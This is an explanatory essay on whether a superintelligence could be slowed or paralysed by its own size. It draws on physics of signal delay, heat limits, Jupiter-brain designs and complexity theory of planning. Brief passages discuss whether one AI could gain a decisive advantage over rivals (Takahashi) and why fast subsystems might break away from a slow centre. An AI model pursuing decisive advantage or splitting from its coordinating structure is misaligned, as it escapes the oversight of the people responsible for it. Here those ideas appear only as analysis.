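# Could a superintelligence be too slow or too paralysed to act? Limits on processing vast data

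## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system, single or collective, that far exceeds human abilities across virtually all cognitive tasks. Some people think such a system could become too large to act effectively. A very large system has to move data between its parts, wait for answers and decide when it has thought enough. They argue that these demands grow until the system becomes slow, splits into parts that no longer act together, or stops acting at all. Most writing about superintelligence treats size as an advantage, since a larger machine can hold more data and run more computations at once. Critics of the claim reply that a superintelligence could act on partial information and let its fast parts work alone.

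### The argument

The case for slowness has four premises, each with a short name in brackets:

1. The system must integrate all its data before it acts (full integration).
2. Integration takes longer as the data and the system grow (growing delay).
3. The world changes faster than integration finishes (a faster world).
4. The system has no good way to act earlier (no early exit).

Let T be the time the system needs to integrate its data, and τ the time within which it must act for the action to be of any use. A faster world means that T is larger than τ. Full integration and no early exit together prevent the system from acting before T has passed, so every action comes too late or suits conditions that have since changed. Growing delay is the reason to expect trouble from large systems in particular. It isn't enough to establish the conclusion by itself, because T could rise with size and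 still stay below τ for every task anyone cares about.

Full integration and no early exit are separate premises, though they look alike. Full integration describes how the system works, while no early exit concerns what it could do instead. A machine that waits for all its data could switch to a quicker method, unless every quicker method gives bad results. The argument therefore depends heavily on no early exit.

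In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Stephen Wolfram makes a mild version of the claim that a superintelligence could be too slow. He describes a human brain as taking input from a few million sensors, passing it through about 100 billion neurons and, a few times a second, taking something like a majority vote on what to do next. He expects that a brain will probably be slower to decide the more data it must process, and he notes that animals with smaller brains generally react faster. The essay also contains points against the claim. Brains exploit regularities in the world that let them skip most of the detail instead of simulating it step by step, which is an early exit. Wolfram also tentatively suggests that brains produce a single stream of decisions because an animal cannot walk in two directions at once. A system that controls thousands of machines does not have that reason to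 make one decision at a time.

### The terms, in a restaurant

A busy restaurant can illustrate the technical terms. Suppose a waiter walks to the kitchen to ask whether any sea bass is left, then walks back with the answer. Latency is the time between the question and the answer. Bandwidth is the number of order slips that can pass through the kitchen hatch each minute or, in a computer network, the amount of data a link can carry per second. A wider hatch raises the bandwidth but doesn't reduce the latency, because the waiter still has to walk. Network load is the share of the hatch's capacity in use. Slips go straight through at half load, but waiting times rise steeply as the load nears 100%.

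If the last sea bass leaves the kitchen while the waiter is walking back, the table gets stale information, meaning information about a state of the world that has changed by the time anyone uses it. The manager could prevent this by synchronisation, making everyone stop until they all have the same list of what is left, but the restaurant would then serve very little food. Deliberation is computation spent on choosing an action before taking it, such as the head chef's thinking about which dish to start. In coherent action, the parts of a system serve one plan and rely on compatible information, as when four plates reach one table together.

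"Compatible" is a weaker requirement than "identical", so the pastry cook does not need to know about the fish. The restaurant also has plenty of early exits. Bread goes out before anyone has ordered, and an experienced waiter answers most questions without walking anywhere.

### Slow for what?

A delay is long or short only in relation to a task. At 100 km/h a car covers 28 metres in one second, so steering that responds a second late is useless. In a research programme whose experiments each take a week, one second is less than two millionths of the time one experiment takes.

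Research is also slowed by the time experiments take, which is a different delay from the one in the argument. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models an agent for which the time per experiment stays the same however intelligent the agent becomes, which the paper identifies as its strongest assumption. A superintelligent agent might design tests that settle several hypotheses at once, or find faster proxies. The paper's answer is that each new method needs calibration against reality, which takes further experiments. That answer seems only partly convincing, since a laboratory calibrates a method once and saves time whenever it uses the method again. Either way, the delay comes from waiting for cells to grow or metal to fatigue, and a less intelligent agent would have to wait just as long, so slow research would not show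 that a superintelligence had been overwhelmed by its own data.

### Late, divided or inert

People who worry about an overloaded superintelligence have at least three outcomes in mind, and they often slide from one to another.

The mildest is late action, in which the system acts after the moment has passed or on stale information. The four premises support nothing stronger than this, and all four are needed to show that the lateness results from size.

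Loss of unity is a different problem, in which the parts keep acting but stop serving one plan. It requires growing delay and parts whose states change faster than messages can cross between them. It also requires full integration to be false, because parts that always waited for one another would stay united but act late. For a given decision, a designer can therefore reduce lateness by accepting some disunity, or the reverse. A critic who assumes the full amount of both counts the same delay twice.

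Writers on very large computers mostly discuss this second outcome. In *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) report on a meeting where about 25 researchers discussed hypothetical minds that draw their energy from stars or black holes. They put the delay at about 10 minutes for a mind around a Sun-like star, and at days to years for one around the giant black hole at a galaxy's centre. They suggest that latency may matter more than available power in determining whether such a mind is one coherent intelligence or a looser federation of sub-minds. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a galaxy-sized system, which it uses as a deliberately extreme case in an argument for small models. Neither conclusion implies that the parts would be inactive, since a federation of very capable members could be extremely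 busy.

Paralysis means failing to act when acting would serve the agent's own goals better than further thought. The classic illustration is a story in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) about three robots, each of which must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon. The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out at once. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but does not realise that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb too. The Next robot, R1D1, checks the consequences of its plan before acting, and the bomb explodes while it is proving that the wagon's wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The designers then teach R2D1 to set irrelevant consequences aside. It is still outside the room, listing the thousands of consequences it has decided to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

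R1 shows why "just act sooner" is not a complete reply to the argument. The other two robots were not large and did not have to wait for messages from distant parts. They failed because they had no good rule for what to think about and when to stop, which is a failure of early exit. An outside observer could not have told whether R1D1 was late or paralysed, because the bomb went off first.

The four premises can lead to paralysis if we also assume that the system restarts its integration whenever its data change, and that the data always change before it finishes. Such a system never acts. Restarting every time is a specific and rather poor design, and anyone who predicts paralysis needs to explain why a superintelligence would keep to it. Passivity is the broader term for rarely acting, whether by failure or by choice. An agent that waits because waiting serves its goals is passive but not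 paralysed.

### Where the worry came from

An early version of the claim appeared in October 1998 on the Extropian mailing list, a forum for people who expected technology to transform the human mind and body. A participant signing as den Otter had claimed that tiny posthuman minds would stand no chance against a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet. Mark Grant asked how fast anyone can think "when light takes nearly a second to cross your brain" (quoted in den Otter, 1998, *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians*). Light actually takes about half a second to cross Jupiter and nearly a second to make the round trip. Grant doubted that such machines would be much use, except for running trillions of uploads (minds copied into computers) in one shared reality.

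Most of the later debate already appears in the answers in that thread. Den Otter proposed that the giant could run its "essential self" on a small part of its mass, while the rest served as backup or worked more slowly on low-priority problems. The mind would then not need to be fully integrated, since the core would not have to wait for the rest. When the economist Robin Hanson asked how the giant would fare against a crowd of small minds of the same total cost, den Otter answered that the crowd would have to cooperate flawlessly to match a centralised decision-maker. That is a fair point about coherent action, but it applies to the small core rather than to the whole planet-sized mind.

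John Clark started from the speed of nerve signals, about 100 metres a second. Light is 3,000,000 times faster, so he reckoned that a brain 600 miles wide could pass a signal from end to end as quickly as a human brain does. He would call anything much larger a colony of closely cooperating individuals, though he added that a human mind is not just one thing either. He also said that the 600-mile brain would think 3,000,000 times faster than a person. Both claims can be true only if the, second is about neighbouring components, which might exchange signals that much faster, because a thought that needed the whole width would run at human pace. A follow-up message of 23 October 1998, apparently from Grant again, asked what use human pace would be against microscopic rivals that think much faster. If speed is judged against rivals, a mind can be slow even when it is quick enough for every task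 in the physical world.

Keith Henson, an engineer who had taken part in the early discussions on the list, stated the worry more fully in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, an article of 12 April 2012. He wrote that a mind cannot "be of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation because of light-speed delay (Henson, 2012). He set two seconds of felt delay as the limit for something like a telephone conversation. For minds running a million times faster than a human brain, that corresponds to two millionths of a second on the clock, enough for light to travel 300 metres and back. He therefore concluded that fast communities would shrink to a few hundred metres across. Some of his other figures are too high. Light takes about 33 minutes to reach the far side of Earth's orbit and return, which at that speed-up would feel like some 63 years, not the 2,169 he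 gives, though that is still a long delay. When Henson reposted the article to the list, Jason Resch (2024) replied in *Upload/Download* that he thought the conclusion about planet-sized and larger brains was right.

Henson describes a loss of unity. Speeding up a mind makes a wait feel longer but does not change its length in clock time, so the mind responds to the outside world no later than before. Readers who commented on the article saw other gaps in the argument. One pointed out that Magellan's backers did not sit idle during the three years of his voyage, and that a faster mind could likewise run a thousand times as many projects at once. Another, Tim Freeman, accepted that organised communities might have to be small but replied that growth does not need organisation. He said the result would be a universe full of computers run by "squabbling fiefdoms", which would be disunited but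 not passive.

### What a superintelligence is, and what limits it

Whether a superintelligence could be slow depends partly on how the term is defined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines artificial superintelligence as a general AI with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. "Superhuman" here means better than large groups of human experts, not just individuals. The report gives the example of a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

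Their definition allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, so a system that lost its unity could still qualify. Part of the answer about speed is also true by definition, since a system that took longer than the experts would fall short of the illustration they give. Dennett went further when he wrote that a creature that needs a million years to solve a problem is not intelligent at all. But a system could finish a decade's project in one year and still react too slowly to catch a falling cup, so the definition settles the question of speed for long projects but not for short deadlines.

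Genewein and colleagues also list what they regard as fundamental limits:

| Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the minimum energy for erasing information, the maximum speed of computation, and the maximum information in a finite space with finite energy |
| Real time | Experiments on weather, organisms, economies or societies that no simulation can replace with enough precision; large simulations also take time |
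| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy, and building the others costs time and resources |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement, which restrict prediction and control |
| Complexity theory | Problems that demand impractical amounts of computation, though often only in the worst case |
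| Logic | Questions that no computation can settle, as in Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem |

The report notes that it is hard to tell from the limits in the table whether a concrete capability, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain, is out of reach. The same applies to slowness. Light certainly takes time to cross a machine, but whether that makes the machine miss a deadline depends on the machine and the deadline. The row on complexity theory includes an exception, because approximate solutions often do well with far less computation than the worst case requires. Alongside these limits, the report lists advantages that grow with computing power, including faster internal processing and high-bandwidth sharing of experience between copies.

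### Which evidence bears on which premise

Calculations from physics give a minimum T for a system of a given size. They are relevant to growing delay but don't settle whether the system has to wait at all. Measurements of computer networks, and of AI training and serving across many chips, show how far real machines exceed that minimum. They also show how often engineers make the parts wait for one another, so they test full integration as well as growing delay.

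Complexity theory identifies decisions that no machine can compute exactly in the time available. Those proofs support the premise that a machine cannot stop early with a good enough answer only where approximate answers are also bad. The theory of bounded rationality, which studies how to choose well with limited time, information and computing power, addresses that premise directly because it covers when further thought is no longer worth the time and computing power it uses. Experiments on AI systems that reason for longer test whether extra deliberation improves their decisions and whether they stop.

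Testing whether the world changes too fast for an AI requires a live clock, a test condition in which the environment keeps changing while the AI computes its next action. An ordinary benchmark stays the same until the AI answers, so it can't show whether the answer came too late. Brains and organisations can act despite their size and slow internal links, so they are evidence about full integration and about how much unity coherent action needs.

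## Calculations from physics: how size slows a single thinking system

Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the size of a machine sets a minimum for T, the time it needs to integrate its data. Suppose that one part of the machine sends a question to another part at distance L, over a link where signals move at speed v. The question arrives after L/v and the answer takes just as long to come back, so the round trip takes 2L/v. A processor could have done other work in the meantime. Its cycle time is the time it takes over one elementary step, and dividing by that gives the number of steps that pass during the wait:

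round trip in cycles = 2L / (v × cycle time)

A signal in optical fibre moves at about 70% of the speed of light, according to Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on the consequences of faster computing. That is roughly 200,000 km per second. A round trip through fibre along a 300-metre data hall takes 3 microseconds, in which a processor running at 1 GHz, a billion cycles a second, completes 3,000 cycles. For a fibre path of 20,000 km, halfway round the Earth, the round trip takes 0.2 seconds, or 200 million cycles. A round trip across a computer as wide as Jupiter, about 140,000 km, would take about 0.93 seconds even if signals travelled at the full speed of light.

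A planet-sized system would be extremely slow compared with its own parts, but not especially slow compared with a human mind, which takes a few tenths of a second to respond as a whole. A processor in the Jupiter-sized machine would go through 930 million cycles while waiting for an answer. The Earth-sized network exchanges signals at about the pace of a human reaction, and the Jupiter-sized computer is only a few times slower.

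A system-wide decision needs at least one round trip. Some decisions take many exchanges, each depending on the one before, and a thousand in a row would take over three minutes on the Earth-sized network and over fifteen minutes on the Jupiter-sized computer. The number of exchanges depends on how engineers divide up the work, but physics fixes the time each one takes.

Moving the data takes time too, equal to the amount of data divided by the bandwidth. Curtis and colleagues, in their report on the Dyson Minds workshop, estimate that a radio link carrying a few gigabits per second would need around a full day to send 10 terabytes, which would fit on a modest hard drive. For a system with vast data, the transfer time could easily exceed the signal delay. A simple remedy is to add links, since a second one doubles the bandwidth.

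### What a system can consult before a deadline

By the same formula, a system that must act within a time τ can consult only parts within a distance of vτ/2, because answers from farther away would arrive too late. The table applies this limit to some deadlines from Sandberg's 2018 paper, assuming that signals travel through fibre and computing takes no time.

| Task | Time available | Farthest part that can answer |
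|---|---|---|
| Fast automated share trade | Under 10 milliseconds | Under 1,000 km away |
| Deciding whether to fire an airbag | 15–30 milliseconds | 1,500–3,000 km away |
| Decisions while driving | Seconds to tens of seconds | Anywhere on Earth |
| Responding to a missile fired between Islamabad and Delhi | About 5 minutes | Anywhere on Earth, over a thousand times |

A worldwide system that consulted all its parts before every decision would miss the first two deadlines. But it has no reason to consult them before triggering an airbag, which simple dedicated electronics could already do in the early 1970s.

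In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), Koichi Takahashi of the Japanese research institute RIKEN develops this point into a general limit on AI, arguing that the distance between an agent's main computing elements caps how fast it can respond. For any given response time, only a certain amount of hardware is close enough to be useful, and adding hardware further away doesn't help in a contest decided by speed. He counts this among the obstacles to a single AI gaining a decisive advantage over all others.

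An agent could try to get round the limit by placing copies of itself near the places where it might have to act. Takahashi replies with two theorems about distributed computers. The first shows that when links between sites fail, a system cannot guarantee both that all copies hold the same information and that all of them keep answering. The second shows that a single failed process can stop a group from being sure of reaching agreement in finite time. He concedes that waiting for repairs usually solves both problems in practice, but a system that needs to respond fast may not have time to wait.

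This is a good argument that extra computing power eventually stops helping with fast tasks, but it doesn't show that extra power makes an agent slower. A machine 10,000 km wide contains many machines 10 km wide, and each can respond as quickly as a separate rival of the same size if it is allowed to act without input from the rest. Den Otter's small core, in the 1998 thread, relied on the same idea. Takahashi's limit gives a reason to expect lateness only if we also assume that the system is fully integrated.

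*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) describes a limit, published by Fisher in 1988, on how much work parallel processors can do in a given time. If identical processors fill space at a fixed density, signals can arrive within t steps from processors up to a distance proportional to t, so about t³ processors can contribute to the answer. Each can do at most t steps of work, for a total of about t⁴. A job that takes one processor W steps therefore takes at least about the fourth root of W steps, however many processors share it. If W is 10²⁴, the minimum is around a million steps, or a millisecond at 1 GHz, ignoring constant factors.

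Fisher's calculation confirms that delay grows with the size of the job, but only slowly. Doubling the time allows up to sixteen times the work. This is a best case, because it assumes that the work divides perfectly among the processors, and much work does not.

### Faster parts and longer waits

Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) is an earlier and more detailed study of "Jupiter brains" and similar systems. It measures delay with a ratio, S, which is the time a signal takes to cross the system divided by the time one part takes to change state. Sandberg's rough figures give a human brain an S of about 1. When S is high, each part can change state many times before a signal from the other side of the system reaches it. The paper ends by describing three hypothetical machines.

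| Machine | Design | Typical internal delay | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | Diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 km | About 0.04 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Uranos | Swarm of computers around a Sun-like star, at the Earth's distance | 660 seconds | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chronos | Ball of quark matter with a radius of about 100 km | About 0.001 seconds | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Chronos has by far the highest S and also the shortest delay. Its parts would switch at the pace of nuclear reactions, so a millisecond would be extremely long relative to their switching time, but still short enough to deploy an airbag in time. (Chronos is physically doubtful. Sandberg relies on rapid rotation to hold it up, while a non-rotating body of that mass would be a black hole at any radius below about 740,000 km.) S is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine will respond too late to outside events. It is more useful for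 judging how loosely the parts are integrated, which matters for loss of unity.

Better processors raise S without lengthening any delay, as with Henson's fast minds. In 2018 Sandberg estimated that ordinary switches were about 100,000 times slower than the limits for normal matter, while communication already ran close to the speed of light. If processors became 100,000 times faster, a round trip in the 300-metre hall would still take 3 microseconds, but it would last 300 million cycles instead of 3,000.

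Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see fast parts as a great advantage. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if it took 1,000 sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, a transistor switching a billion times a second could do the work of a million spikes in that second, so the machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

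Yudkowsky and Soares present this as an illustration of what is physically possible and don't claim to know how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron. The 1,000 operations cover the signal a spike carries but not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. The two say they would be surprised if that computation needed many more than a thousand steps in series. The assumption seems reasonable for the purpose, but the calculation covers only the parts and the number of steps in series, not the distance between the parts.

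Sandberg estimated in a 1999 paper that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over at most 30,000 km before delays began to slow it down. Light covers that distance in a tenth of a second. A mind running 10,000 times faster would have to fit within 3 km, which is ample for a data centre but much too small for a network that spans continents. If such a mind spread across the Earth, it would have fast regions, like John Clark's 600-mile brain, but thoughts involving the whole system would run at roughly human pace.

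### Why the parts cannot all sit close together

Packing the parts more tightly would shorten every delay calculated so far, and storage takes up little room. Sandberg cites an estimate of about ten atoms per bit for molecular memory, or some 5 × 10²¹ bits in a cubic centimetre. Gravity becomes a problem at planetary size. Sandberg estimates that a solid diamond sphere would collapse under its own weight beyond a radius of about 9,760 km. Halving the density doubles the maximum radius and quadruples the mass, which allows more computing power but lengthens the delays.

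Cables are a bigger problem than storage. In Sandberg's Zeus, the number of long-range links grows with the number of processors, and so with the cube of the radius. Each link is about as long as the radius, so the total space they occupy grows with the fourth power of the radius. On his numbers, the links fill about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer only 1,350 metres thick around an interior full of connections. Adding links to raise bandwidth in a machine like this therefore increases latency, because the extra cables push the processors further apart.

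Heat also limits how densely and quickly a machine can compute. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × temperature × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. That is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and Takahashi puts the switching energy of a modern computer several thousand times higher. Sandberg calculates that even at this minimum, a machine that erased 10¹² bits in each cubic centimetre 10¹⁵ times a second would release 2.8 million watts from every cubic centimetre and would vaporise.

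Landauer's principle applies only to operations that lose information, as the physicist Seth Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Reversible computing keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it avoids the heat released by erasure, but a machine still has to erase bits when it corrects errors. Zeus, at 4 degrees above absolute zero, could shed enough heat for 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second. Sandberg puts its maximum speed at 10⁴⁹ operations a second, and at that speed fewer than one operation in 10¹⁶ could erase anything.

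Heat leaves a machine through its surface, and a sphere's surface grows more slowly than its volume. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) calculates that the maximum rate of sustained computing therefore grows with surface area if the computing is irreversible, and with the square root of area times volume if it is reversible. Doubling a sphere's radius doubles the delay across it but multiplies the maximum rate by only four for irreversible computing and about 5.7 for reversible computing, compared with eight if the rate grew with volume. Stricter limits apply at astronomical sizes, where gravity matters, and the strictest grows only in proportion to the radius. *Realizable Circuit Complexity* (2025) adds a similar heat limit to Fisher's calculation, which had assumed that communication was reversible.

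Running a processor faster also takes more energy per operation. *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (2021) compares two ideal computers that must finish ever larger problems in a fixed time. The serial computer has to speed up as the problems grow, so its energy per operation rises without limit. The parallel computer adds processors and can stay close to Landauer's minimum. A designer who wants to save energy will therefore prefer many slow processors to a few fast ones, but many processors take up more space.

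So Landauer's principle affects delay indirectly, by making designers spread their machines out, while Bremermann's limit does not affect it. Bremermann's limit is a maximum rate of computation for an isolated physical system, and *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) notes that it follows from constants of nature such as the speed of light. Lloyd reports that critics faulted Bremermann's use of the uncertainty principle, and he derives a limit of the same kind from a system's energy. Under Lloyd's limit, a one-kilogram computer that used all its mass-energy for computation could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This total is the same whether a few fast logic gates or many slow ones share the energy, and it does not depend on how long messages take to travel.

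The Bekenstein bound is the maximum information that a region of given radius and energy can hold. It implies a smallest possible size for any memory, and so a shortest possible time for a signal to cross it. Foreseeable machines would store information far less densely than the bound allows. By Sandberg's figures, the bound would allow about four million bits in a single hydrogen atom, compared with one bit for every ten atoms in molecular memory.

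Even a sceptic can accept that machines could improve a lot before reaching these limits. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) doubts that machine intelligence will see runaway growth, but grants that the physical limits on electronic machines are probably much higher than those on brains. It suggests that intelligence might first meet other limits that emerge from complexity, just as there seems to be a limit on how many stable relationships a person can maintain. That is possible, but the paper supports the idea only with an analogy and doesn't describe a mechanism that would slow a large machine down.

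### Designs that do not wait for every part

People react quickly although conduction in their brains is slow. Sandberg explained in 1999 that fast low-level systems manage most perception and behaviour on their own, while slower high-level systems regulate them when needed. He conjectured that a mind with more layers could grow much larger without losing its high-level unity. Its top layers would be slow, but this would matter little because the lower layers would do most of the work. His only working example of such a system is the human mind, so it is uncertain how many layers one could add.

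Curtis and colleagues describe a similar design for minds around stars and black holes, under the motto "map locally, reduce rarely". Each region would work on its own share of a problem (mapping), and the regions would combine their results (reducing) only when the task required it. Fast controllers would sit near the equipment that collects energy and sheds heat. Each ring of the swarm would have a handful of coordinators, and the mind would have one global synchroniser if it needed coherence. Over time the slow layers would shape the goals and incentives of the fast ones.

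In these designs, the builder can trade power against delay. A compact swarm has shorter delays but collects less energy, and its parts may overheat if they orbit too close to a bright source. Curtis and colleagues consider a black hole with the mass of a million suns, swallowing gas at about the highest steady rate. A radiator would have to orbit about one parsec away to stay near room temperature, and light takes 3.3 years to travel that far. Around the much dimmer black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, the swarm could orbit at about 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which light covers in about 14 hours. The larger swarm is slow because its builder chose a very bright source of power, which intelligence does not require.

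The delays are far worse for bulk data. At one parsec from a black hole of ten million solar masses, an orbit takes about 30,000 years. Curtis and colleagues calculate that a radio link would take about as long to send one zettabyte (a trillion gigabytes), so larger amounts would arrive sooner on storage devices drifting round the orbit. If such a mind pooled everything it knew before each action, it would be paralysed in practice. Curtis and colleagues propose sending urgent messages by electromagnetic signals and letting the bulk data follow.

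The workshop report suggests that a coherent mind may have no maximum size if its architecture can adapt to ever longer delays. It presents no simulation of such a mind, though participants discussed building a simulator. Curtis and colleagues also admit that independent expert modules, which rarely synchronise, are not ideal for a single coherent mind. A mind with no maximum size is plausible if its parts need only compatible information. A plan that stays sensible for a century can tolerate a delay of 3.3 years, but if local events upset the plan every week, the regions must either improvise or follow outdated instructions.

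Subsystems that improvise may break away from the centre. Sandberg points out in his 2018 paper that when local processing speeds up and communication does not, waiting for the centre holds subsystems back more and more, which may give them an incentive to leave. Copies that share the same goals would have less reason to do so, because the risk comes from conflicting goals as well as delay.

Sandberg also notes that faster computing cannot shorten a decision indefinitely, because enough information has to arrive first. Acting sooner means accepting more uncertainty. Faster sensors don't remove this limit, because each reading captures less light or sound and is therefore noisier. As with slow experiments, a small machine would have to wait just as long as a large one.

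### A size limit on conscious moments

One recent calculation sets a strict limit on the size of a unified mind, in a particular sense of "unified". Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, a preprint without peer review, derives the inequality

D ≤ κvθ

Here D is the distance between the two farthest physical sites that contribute to one conscious moment, v is the maximum signal speed and θ is how long the moment lasts. The factor κ depends on which sites have to communicate with each other. The inequality rests on two postulates:

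1. At some instant during the moment, all its ingredients, such as sensations and thoughts, are physically present together. It isn't enough for each to occur at a different time within the moment (co-instantiation).
2. The sites exchange signals in both directions before the moment ends (within-window exchange).

The same round-trip calculation gives κ. If every site must exchange signals directly with every other, a round trip between the farthest pair takes 2D/v, which must not exceed θ, so κ is 1/2. If all signals pass through a central hub, each site's signals only have to travel to the hub and back, so κ is 1. For a moment of 20 milliseconds and signals travelling at 10 metres a second, the maximum size is 10 cm without a hub and 20 cm with one.

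Bennett states that the bound does not apply if either postulate is false, and he proposes tests for both. One test would look for moments that appear unified by some measurable sign even though their ingredients never occur at the same time. Even if both postulates hold for consciousness, competent action requires neither. For example, an engineer can build a sound bridge by combining a measurement from last week with a calculation from this morning.

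The limit is also less restrictive than it looks when signals are fast. If signals travel at the speed of light through a hub and a conscious moment lasts a tenth of a second, the system could be 30,000 km across, the same as Sandberg's figure for a human-like mind. Bennett doubts that present-day computers can be conscious, but because of their architecture, not their size. When people and AI systems are too far apart to share a conscious moment, he writes, the result is "a bigger committee" and not a bigger mind. His inequality does not cover how soon the committee acts or how well it chooses.

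## Proofs from complexity theory: which decisions cannot be computed in time

The time a decision takes depends on how long each step of the computation takes, which physics determines, and on how many steps the decision needs. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, deals with the number of steps. Several of its theorems show that no machine can compute, in a reasonable time, every decision of an ideal agent, one that draws exactly the right conclusions from its data and always picks the best plan. Most of these theorems rest on assumptions that nearly all experts accept.

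### How running time grows

Complexity theorists describe an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. If the steps grow like n², doubling the input quadruples the work, but if they grow like 2ⁿ, adding a single item doubles it. A computer that performs a billion steps a second takes 13 days to perform 2⁵⁰ steps, about 37 years for 2⁶⁰ and 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰. Because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time, so raw speed helps a superintelligence very little when the steps grow exponentially.

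The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length n ("polynomial time"). NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short proofs that are quick to check. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether a round trip through a list of cities exists within a given distance. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed tour, but finding a short enough one may be very hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. Most experts believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

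PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes. NEXP contains the problems whose yes answers have proofs that are at most exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

### Counting the plans of a sluice keeper

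Suppose a keeper operates a sluice gate on a river. Every hour she can open it, close it or leave it alone, and then an imprecise gauge reads "high" or "low". The horizon, h, is the number of decisions she plans ahead.

There are 3ʰ fixed sequences of h actions, but a sensible plan also depends on the gauge readings. It needs one action for the start, one for each of the two possible first readings, one for each of the four possible pairs of readings, and so on. That makes 2ʰ − 1 choices with three options each, or 3^(2ʰ − 1) possible plans. If a second keeper works a gate downstream, with her own gauge and no way to communicate with the first, the number of joint plans is the square of that.

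| Horizon | Fixed sequences | Plans that use the gauge | Joint plans for two keepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 27 | 2,187 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 81 | 14 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 243 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10⁴⁸⁸ | 10⁹⁷⁶ |

A good algorithm need not try every plan, so it can take fewer steps than there are plans. If the keeper could see the exact water level, she could work backwards, finding the best last action for each level, then the best action an hour earlier given those answers, and so on. With 100 possible levels and a horizon of ten, this takes about 300,000 steps. Complexity theory studies when such shortcuts exist.

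### Inference and planning

Before she plans, the keeper has to judge how high the water probably is. A common tool for such judgements is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables, such as rainfall, water level and gauge reading, with arrows showing which depend directly on which. Gregory Cooper proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990) that computing exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard. His proof turns a logical puzzle into a network where one variable has a chance of being true only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to compute the probabilities would also be a fast way to solve the puzzles. The result applies to methods that must work on every network. Fast exact methods exist for networks in which at most one path connects any two variables.

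Settling for approximate probabilities does not make the problem tractable in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* (1993) that, for any fixed error below 1/2, it is NP-hard to guarantee an answer within that error. Always answering "one half" is never wrong by more than 1/2, so unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a better error bound than that useless answer on every network. This is a much stronger reason than Cooper's theorem to doubt that a system can always stop early with a good enough answer.

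But Dagum and Luby's proof needs networks with probabilities at or very near zero, which let it encode strict logical rules. In 1997 they published a fast randomised method for networks without such extreme probabilities, at least when the agent conditions on only a few observations. The difficulty of inference therefore depends on what the agent is reasoning about, and noisy gauges are easier than a combination lock, which follows strict rules.

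Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied planning in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). A Markov decision process is a problem like the keeper's, where each action changes the state of the world with known probabilities and has a known cost. If the agent always sees the state, it can compute the best plan in polynomial time. If it sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete, and if it gets partial information, as the keeper does, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The last two results assume that the agent plans over no more steps than there are states.

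That paper has two further results that matter for very large machines. First, adding processors probably can't cut planning time to almost nothing, even when the agent can observe the full state of its environment. Second, when the agent can observe only part of that state, planning in advance probably isn't a general solution, at least if the agent must act optimally. However long its designers compute beforehand, an agent with reasonable memory and little time per action probably can't follow the best policy in every such problem.

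### Parts that cannot share everything

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied two or more agents that share one goal but each act on their own observations. They proved that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete, even for two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. Because NEXP provably contains problems outside P, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, whether or not P equals NP.

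The difficulty comes from what each agent doesn't know about the other. A single keeper can compress all her past readings into one set of probabilities for the water level and use those to plan. With two keepers, the upstream keeper's best action depends on what the downstream keeper will do, which depends on readings the upstream keeper never sees. Neither can improve her plan without considering the other's whole plan.

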